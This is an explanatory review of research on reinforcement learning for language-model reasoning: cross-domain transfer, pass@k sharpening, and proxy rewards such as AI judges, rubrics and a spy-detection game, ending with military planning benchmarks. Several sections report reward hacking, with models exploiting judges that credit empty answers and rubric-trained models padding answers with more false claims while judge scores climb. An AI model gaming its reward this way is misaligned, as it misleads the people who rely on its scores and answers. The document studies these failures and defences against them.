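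Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested more combinations of subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects, and trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and tables unless they practised on them directly. On a logic-grid puzzle, the 7-billion-weight model trained on the whole Guru collection scored 39.4, while three models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less.

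Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference. The base models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so further training on almost anything could bring out that knowledge. This is plausible, but they inferred what was in the pretraining data from what is generally known about pretraining and did not measure it. The table-to-simulation gain that Yang and colleagues found doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because they used different base models.

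The difficulty of the training problems also affects how well gains carry over. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, the model's AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Choosing training problems to maximize mathematics scores may therefore make a model worse at programming.

Some of the reported harm probably comes from how models format their answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. Its average on logic puzzles rose from 9 to 24, while its average on code fell from 67 to 61. The code average combines two similar tests. The HumanEval score rose from 70 to 82, and the other fell from 65 to 39. Training the base model on an arithmetic game lowered the code average to 30, but a version already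 trained to follow instructions lost only about two points from the same game. The group also read the outputs of a model trained on code and found that it had picked up a rigid format and that the grader often couldn't extract its answers to other kinds of question. Part of the average loss that Hu and colleagues measured may have the same cause.

### Changing the reward instead of the subject

Most of these studies change the problems but keep the same kind of reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model that was not given the correct answer.

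| Training problems | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

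The AlpacaEval score is the rate at which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. Mathematics training with an answer check raised it from 4.3 to 29.9, so there was some transfer to open-ended work. But chat training with a reward model reached 61.2 and did about as well in mathematics and code. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3.

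An AI judge also awarded these scores, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The advantage remained on a second benchmark that corrects for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), so longer or better-formatted answers don't fully explain it. Still, the reward model was trained on a large set of preferences about chat answers, and one for military plans would need a similar set from officers.

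### When a learned strategy fails

A skill can also fail to carry over within a single kind of task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to run small programs backwards. Each problem gave the code of a function and an output made of digits, and the model had to find two inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 23. The 2 must have come from 2 or 7, and the 3 from 3 or 8, so 23, 28, 73 and 78 all work. Pang and Wang call this strategy derivation. The alternative is enumeration, trying 00, 01, 02 and so on. For a ten-digit output, derivation takes ten short steps, while for enumeration there are ten billion candidates to try.

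After training, the model scored about 90% on functions it had not seen and used derivation in 85% of its attempts. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the researchers asked for more solutions, but fell to 6% when they switched to functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On the three harder test sets, the model used derivation less than half the time, and most of its failures were long enumerations that reached the length limit.

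The model had reached its correct answers in training through sound reasoning, so inspecting that reasoning would have revealed no problem. Pang and Wang recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding an equal number of problems with exactly one solution. These were less like the test problems than the original training set, but they rewarded derivation more consistently. The task is artificial, but if the same thing happens in planning, a model could reason soundly in every practice scenario and then guess in a real crisis that looks different.

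### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. One view is that it mostly "sharpens" the base model, making it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

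$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 27.5%. With 64 attempts at each problem, it is almost certain to solve A and has a 96% chance of solving B, for an average of about 98%. If training then raises A to 95% and lowers B to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 47.5%, but the 64-attempt average falls to 50%.

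Real models show a milder form of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 14-billion-weight model whose single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points while its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 grade-school arithmetic problems after training that it had previously got wrong. Before this training, it could solve all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Longer training did produce a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

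Sharpening can work without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a method by Karan and Du that comes close to GRPO on a standard mathematics test by sampling from the base model differently. The method raises the probability of each response to a power, then rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. If the base model gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, squaring and rescaling turns these into 69% and 31%. This helps when the better response is already more likely. A verifier can also promote a good response that starts out rare.

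In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) measured where the gains come from by comparing 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they started from. All had trained on competition mathematics, and nearly all had seen little or no physics during reinforcement learning. On physics problems they gained about 4.6 points on average. About 1.7 points came from finishing within the length limit and 2.6 from getting the answer right more reliably. Only 0.3 came from "reach", meaning problems that the trained model solved and the original model got wrong in all eight tries, minus problems where the reverse happened. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up under further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

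Here mathematics training did carry over to a neighbouring subject, because the model applied its existing knowledge more reliably. Yang's starting models had already been trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so they may have had less to gain than a base model would.

Other results support the view that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-weight base model never did. On the logic-grid puzzle, training expanded what both sizes could solve. They also found that sampling more randomly recovers some of the variety lost in training, which makes pass@k an unstable measure. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a better score over many attempts doesn't prove that a model has found a new strategy, although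 it is the clearest practical sign.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They built models with only 100 million weights so that they could control all the training data. Pretraining covered arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42%. It rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training directly on the hardest problems did not produce such gains. On this account, reinforcement learning adds ability when it uses problems slightly harder than those a model can reliably solve, and studies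 that use mathematics well covered in pretraining mostly find sharpening because there is little ability left to add.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a mathematical version of this limit. In their setting a model writes a response of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and receives a reward only if the whole response is correct. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, the number of rewards it needs to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as

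$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the right tokens stand out from the wrong ones. The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of attempts before the first success. It is manageable if the model succeeds one time in a thousand. If the model does no better than guessing at random, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, and for a response of ten tokens with ten options each, the first success takes ten billion attempts on average.

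Checking each token as the model writes it keeps the number of guesses from exploding. The model then needs about ten guesses for each of ten tokens, or 100 in all. This requires a verifier that can judge an unfinished answer. A program can do that for a proof in Lean, but even an experienced officer might not be able to tell whether a half-written campaign plan was likely to become a good one.

The theorem describes a worst case in a simplified model, where training adjusts one final layer and each prompt has a single correct response. Real tasks are often easier. A military problem may have many acceptable plans, and each one adds to the chance that an attempt succeeds. But the result explains why more computing power alone may not make up for a weak base model.

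### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used short training runs and open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Cheng and colleagues found different results at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the limits of small models may not apply to frontier models.

The medical and legal benchmarks in these studies mostly have answer keys, so they measure transfer to other subjects, while Amodei's claim concerns transfer to tasks without an answer key or other check. Chat benchmarks come closer to testing that claim, but they measure which answer a judge likes, and a judge can like a plan that would fail. Leading companies have better evidence, but they train on many subjects at once, so an outsider who sees a new model write a better legal memo can't tell whether the skill came from training on mathematics or on legal memos.

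The largest public experiments date from the second half of 2026 and concern agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks. The run used 64 GPUs and about 13,800 attempts, compared with 5.3 million attempts for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The reward was the fraction of checks an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke something that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On one that tests adding features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. It completed five of 20 projects that take many hours each, up from one, although the training had included nothing of that length.

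Before training, the model's typical failed attempt at the new-feature tasks passed 86% of the relevant tests. It could program but dropped requirements or tested its code too narrowly. The researchers conclude that "a way of finishing work" carried over. All six benchmarks involve computer work that programs can grade. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

A related experiment tested transfer between less similar subjects. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 122-billion-weight model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and documents, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on a demanding software benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and it ran a formal test of its own code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. However, the model had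 first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so the better habits may have come from that imitation. The researchers did only one full run and did not separate the effects of the two stages. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that the training helped the model more reliably apply what it had learned in pretraining.

There is some support for Amodei's expectation, since habits such as checking one's work are useful in almost any job, but similarity between tasks still matters at these model sizes. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models with 35 billion weights to write programs with machine-checked proofs, then evaluated them on three unfamiliar tests. They scored highest on the test most like their training and lowest on the one with a new programming language and a new checker.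 Even on that test, their success rate at writing code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

Training on proofs may be less useful for work that follows set procedures, such as much of the staff work in a military headquarters. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on textbook-based proofs raised scores by 4.5 points on reasoning with specialist knowledge and by 1.2 points on applying systems of rules. It suggests that training on proofs rewards valid arguments more than following a prescribed workflow and its constraints.

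### Fields with little public text

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a base model already partly has, its gains in a subject depend heavily on the pretraining data. Armed forces publish doctrine but keep most real plans secret, and intelligence agencies release few assessments. Biology has an enormous published literature, although failed experiments and practical know-how often go unrecorded.

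Zhang and colleagues tested how much pretraining in a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve harder problems there. They pretrained their tiny models on word problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many simple problems they included from a second setting, such as teachers in a school. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems, half of them from the second setting. Models did not learn to solve the harder problems in the second setting if it made up none or only 0.1% of their pretraining data. With 1%, they learned to solve even the longest problems.

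The 1% figure is hard to apply to a real model. In the experiment it was at most 100 million tokens, or fewer than a thousand long books, which a military archive could supply. But 1% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text would be 148 billion tokens, probably more than any general staff has written. Nobody has shown whether the share or the amount matters. Either way, a state with its own archives could continue pretraining on them before starting reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing a fixed amount of computing between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning.

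Sharpening alone could still be useful. If a strong model writes a good logistics plan one time in five, raising that to four times in five would help a headquarters even if the model learned nothing new. The loss of variety would be a bigger drawback in planning than in mathematics, because commanders like to compare several courses of action (candidate plans for the same mission), and a sharpened model might offer them several versions of the same plan.

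Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on tasks that a model fails at first but solves when given many attempts. In mathematics, a program can find such tasks overnight. For military planning, someone would have to read 128 plans to learn whether any was good. Professionals in *GDPval* needed 109 minutes per review, and at that rate a single task would take about 230 working hours.

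## Can written criteria and AI judges replace an automatic check?

Training on mathematics and code improves a model unevenly in other subjects, so a developer who wants better assessments or plans may prefer to train it on those tasks directly. No program can mark the answers, so the developer needs a substitute verifier. Researchers have tried comparing each answer with an expert's, measuring the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer, and grading against a list of written criteria. These methods have produced gains on questions in medicine, science and other subjects. But they all use proxy rewards, so they are vulnerable to reward hacking.

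### Comparing an answer with an expert's

Exact matching often fails outside mathematics, because two people can write the same correct answer in different words. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that a simple rule could check only 45.4% of the answers in a large collection of Chinese college exam questions. They used a language model as the judge instead. It is given the question, the last step of the trained model's answer and the expert's answer, and it outputs whether the two answers match. This is much easier than marking an answer without the expert's answer, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

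The reward can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or it can be the probability that the judge gives to "match". A judge that is 70% sure then pays 0.7. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight base model in several ways on 30,000 questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics, and tested it on 6,000 others:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Imitation of the experts' answers | 23.1% |
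| Reinforcement learning, rule that looks for the expert's words | 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, 72-billion-weight judge | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-weight judge | 31.2% |

The small judge was trained on 160,000 verdicts from the large one. In the 2026 conference version, Su and colleagues stress that the trained model beat an untrained model ten times its size by 8.6 points. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the score fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rewards from the word-matching rule, but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with rewards from the small judge.

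One weakness is that the 72-billion-parameter model whose judgments shaped the training also graded the test. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes.

Some judges of this kind accept empty or meaningless answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied when a model learns to exploit such a flaw. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the trick with the highest product took over first. The judge's error rate alone identified that trick in only six of those runs.

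Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, and when the model can't solve a problem, a successful trick may be the only attempt that gets any reward. The researchers had deliberately taught their models these tricks because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so their results provide little evidence of how often exploitation would start without that training.

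### Rewarding the probability of the expert's answer

A developer with expert answers can also do without a judge, on the theory that good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. In *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program replaces that answer with the expert's. The model then processes the edited text, which yields a probability for each token of the expert's answer, and the program averages these probabilities. The reward is this average minus the average the model gives the same answer without any reasoning, or zero if the difference is negative.

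Suppose the expert's answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.55. If the average without reasoning is 0.40, the reward is the difference, 0.15. The product of the probabilities, which is the probability of the whole answer, is too sensitive to wording. If the model puts more probability on a synonym and gives the first token 0.01 instead of 0.05, the product falls by 80%, while the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.54.

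Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average score on four general tests rose from 44.9 to 56.1, slightly above the 54.7 achieved with a rule-based reward and the 54.8 achieved with a separately trained verifier. The instruction-following version of the same model already scored 52.2 without any of this training.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, describe a similar method, VeriFree, which directly maximises the probability of the expert's answer. They report that it matches or beats methods that use a verifier and needs less computing power. It did less well when Yu and colleagues reproduced it, scoring 52.6 on the same four tests, though a competitor's reproduction may understate a method's performance.

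Long answers are harder because a model can reach them by many lines of reasoning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed a method called JEPO for such cases. If $x$ is the question, $a$ the reference answer and $z$ a line of reasoning, the ideal would be to raise the left side of this inequality, the log of the average probability over all lines of reasoning. That is difficult to estimate from a few samples, so JEPO raises the right side, which can never be larger:

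$$\log E_z[p(a\mid x,z)] \;\ge\; E_z[\log p(a\mid x,z)]$$

JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On proofs, it raised the probability of the test set's reference proofs more than RLVR did. This is weaker evidence than a score on short answers, because a model may assign a higher probability to a reference proof without being able to write a correct proof itself.

Methods that depend on a reference answer also reward closeness to that answer. This does little harm in an exam, but a sound plan that takes a different approach from the expert's would get almost no reward.

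### Grading against a rubric

A rubric can give full marks to many different answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own list of criteria with weights. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so that $c_j$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

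Suppose the task is to plan a museum trip for 30 schoolchildren. The rubric below is invented, but it uses Gunjal and colleagues' labels and weights. They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the children back by 15:00 | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Provides at least three adults | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
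| Says where the children will eat lunch | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a game for the bus | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids days when the museum is closed | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 3.9. Plan A earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, for a reward of 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74. Plan B earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9, which is also 2.9. Plan B doesn't have enough adults, but its points for lunch and a bus game make up for the ones it loses, so training would treat the plans as equally good. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better than the fixed sum, but it makes the reward harder to inspect.

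Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 medical questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o had written from reference answers. The usual test is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They report that rubric training raised the HealthBench score by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the relative gain was up to 7%.

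A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench itself, helps to explain where the gain comes from:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives one rating | 23.9% |
| Judge gives one rating and sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
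| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the rating judge a reference answer accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, so much of the benefit comes from the expert's knowledge and the rest from the rubric's form. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones when the model had a reference answer to work from, so an expert could write one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

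The HealthBench gains are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and scored the test. If the trained model had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly but that are no better, its score would still have risen. The gain on the science test was smaller, but it is stronger evidence because that test has an answer key.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

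Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of this is statistical. Write a judge's score as $P = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the quality of the answer and $E$ is the judge's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than the average answer. The other point comes from judge error in its favor. Choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores.

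Once training has made the simple improvements in quality, the easiest way to raise the score further may be to trigger the judge's errors, for example with longer or more confident answers. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising.

Researchers studied reward hacking in reward models before they studied it in rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the formal definition of reward hacking to Skalse and colleagues in 2022. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by training against one reward model and using a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell as training went on, a pattern called over-optimisation. DeepSeek had the same problem with its helpfulness reward.

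Even with a rubric, training can raise the judge's score without improving the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, marked the same test answers. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps, then slipped to about 28%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges would not make their scores move in opposite directions.

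### What models exploit in a rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, May 2026) separates these two causes. The group trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each subject. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel. On medical answers produced before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

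To find the judge's mistakes, the group had the panel grade the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

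The group sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion requires several things and the answer supplies only some. A trip plan might have to name a lunch spot and an alternative for rain, and name only the lunch spot.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge fills in something that the answer never says. If a plan mentions "teachers", the judge may assume that there are enough of them.
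- **Loose matches (29%).** The answer deals with the right topic but not the specific point, for example by discussing lunch in general without saying where the children will eat.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the errors are typical of AI judges applying rubrics, and that a better model makes fewer errors of the same kinds.

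To find faults in the rubrics, the group also had the panel compare answers without them. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

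The rubrics' structure is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting, and less than 9% went to accuracy or to things it should avoid. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain. The trained model therefore learned to include more. Its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

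In the museum example, a plan that relies on a nonexistent bus can still earn the full 3.9 points because no criterion requires the bus to be real. Even a perfect judge would correctly award those points, so a stronger judge helped but couldn't fix the problem. Compared with the weak judge, it cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The group ran each configuration only once and found only a correlation between the rubrics' structure and the decline in quality. It also measured quality with a panel of AI judges, which may dislike long answers more than a patient or doctor would. But the judges' taste can't easily explain the loss of factual correctness. HealthBench, too, gives about three quarters of its weight to what an answer contains, so a HealthBench score can rise despite the same decline.

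### Better judges, better rubrics and mixed rewards

A developer can reduce the judge's errors by paying for a stronger judge, at least at intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric rewards, seeing the rubric makes less difference. In all four runs this measure closely tracked the panel's rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same time, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

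At each training step, Yang and colleagues' method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria, the same ones for every attempt at a question, so that no single trick raises the score every time. With an 8-billion-weight model, this raised scores from the stronger judge late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the science score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

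Another approach is to use an automatic check for every part of an answer that allows one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Huawei, does this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a number, a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model has no access to the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An AI judge handles only the remaining criteria. The reward also drops to zero if an answer clearly fails an essential criterion, which would have settled the tie between the two museum plans.

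The Huawei team trained a 30-billion-weight model on three collections of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. With the mixed reward, it scored 4.7 points higher than the base model, but only 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. The benchmarks mostly had definite answers, so they may understate what the judged criteria add. If a plan or an assessment were scored the same way, programs would check fuel, dates and quotations, but the judge would still have to decide whether the argument was any good.

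### Adding criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can often recognise a better answer than it can write. A frozen copy of the original model compares attempts at a task in pairs, one criterion at a time. Each attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts that it beats, so one that beats five of seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Because the other attempts also improve during training, the attempts don't all reach the maximum reward, as they can with a fixed mark.

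Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The group chose this pace after training models on one criterion at a time and seeing small-scale over-optimisation, in which the models kept improving on that criterion but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

With the curriculum, a 4-billion-weight model kept improving at writing short stories for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than an AI judge's score. On HealthBench, the method improved the result by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed general rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each question. The pairwise comparisons contributed little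 there, as the curriculum alone gave 13.4%. The group had built its 13 medical criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria already reflected much of what the test rewards.

### Who supplies the standard

Each of these methods needs expert answers or written criteria. Even the curriculum, which uses no human ratings and no stronger model as judge, starts with a handwritten list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), gives reasons not to leave the list entirely to a model. In one set of difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

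Some kinds of quality may not break down into criteria. The survey cites a study of legal work in which rubric scores correlated only weakly with the known quality ranking (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 is perfect), while direct comparison of pairs reproduced it well (0.91). Legal and intelligence analysis both depend heavily on how well the parts of an argument fit together, so checklists may also be a poor way to grade intelligence assessments.

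Experts can at least test a rubric before a model trains on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes such a test for a system that rewrites search queries. A rubric is used in training only if it ranks good and ordinary examples in the same order as the experts do. Experts then regrade samples from time to time to check whether the rubric still works as well on new material.

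Having experts write reference answers is much cheaper than having them mark every attempt, because one reference can be used to grade thousands of attempts at the same task. Professionals in *GDPval* needed 404 minutes per task. At that rate, writing references for 3,500 tasks would take about 24,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at $50 an hour, while a panel marking a single small training run would need 335,000 hours. But the references also set the standard for grading, so if the experts who write them share a mistaken belief, the model learns it.

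### Turning an open task into a game

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no expert answers. It turns an open task into a game whose setup determines the correct answer. In the paper's version, SpyRL, five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one of them, the spy, sees it with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. A good summary should show that its writer had the whole report, so the copies learn to avoid suspicion by writing better summaries.

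A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes. Let $m_s$ be the number of votes against the spy, $m_j$ the number against another writer $j$, and $\bar m$ the average number against the four writers who saw the full text. With the formula's two constants set to 1, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -(m_s-\bar m), \qquad r_j = \tfrac{1}{4}(m_s-\bar m)-(m_j-\bar m)$$

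Suppose the spy gets three votes, one honest writer gets two and the other three get none. Then $\bar m$ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The honest writer with two votes gets −0.875, and each of the other three gets +1.125. The rewards add up to zero, so one writer's reward can rise only if another's falls.

Only the voters' reward comes from an exact check. The writers are still trying to convince the voters, a group of AI judges trained against a known answer. The votes tracked quality in a sample of 100 games for each of two tasks, where GPT-4o gave lower ranks to the outputs that attracted more suspicion. The method still relies on some human guidance, because the instructions tell voters what to look for in each kind of text.

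The results are good for a reward that costs so little. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them, and they placed the trained 4-billion-weight model's stories above the original model's in 80% to 85% of cases. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the SpyRL model won 56% to 59% of the time against a model trained with rubrics and a 27-billion-weight judge. It roughly tied with a model trained with rubrics and GPT-4o as the judge, winning 48% to 49% of the time. The two rubric runs cost about $200 and $900 in judging fees. Skills carried over between summarising and story writing, but playing the game with mathematics texts made the model worse at both.

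The game suits tasks in which missing information affects the finished work noticeably. Summarising intelligence reports could be one of them, and an agency has plenty of reports from which it could withhold passages. But the program records only who saw the whole text and does not check whether the text is true. A writer who faithfully summarised a report planted by an adversary would avoid suspicion and receive the reward.

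## How well do current models plan military operations, and who can grade them?

*MA-Bench* tests language models on one part of military planning, using a detailed rubric written by researchers at the companies Scale AI and Data Machines. The best of the twenty models in its October 2026 results met 62% of the criteria. The US Air Force has reported a much better result for AI from a series of experiments called DASH. In one experiment, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by military personnel. Both results may be correct, because they concern different parts of planning.

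### Mission analysis and courses of action

In mission analysis, one of the planning steps in American joint doctrine, a staff reads its orders, the intelligence reports and the lists of available forces, and works out the problem it has to solve. It identifies its tasks, including necessary ones that the orders leave out. It also identifies what the force must and must not do, and separates facts from assumptions. It sets out the risks and the information the commander still needs, and sums up the mission in one sentence. The staff then develops several courses of action and compares them. A mistake in the mission analysis can affect every course of action. For example, if the staff treats a rumour about enemy submarines as fact, it may design all of them to avoid submarines that aren't there.

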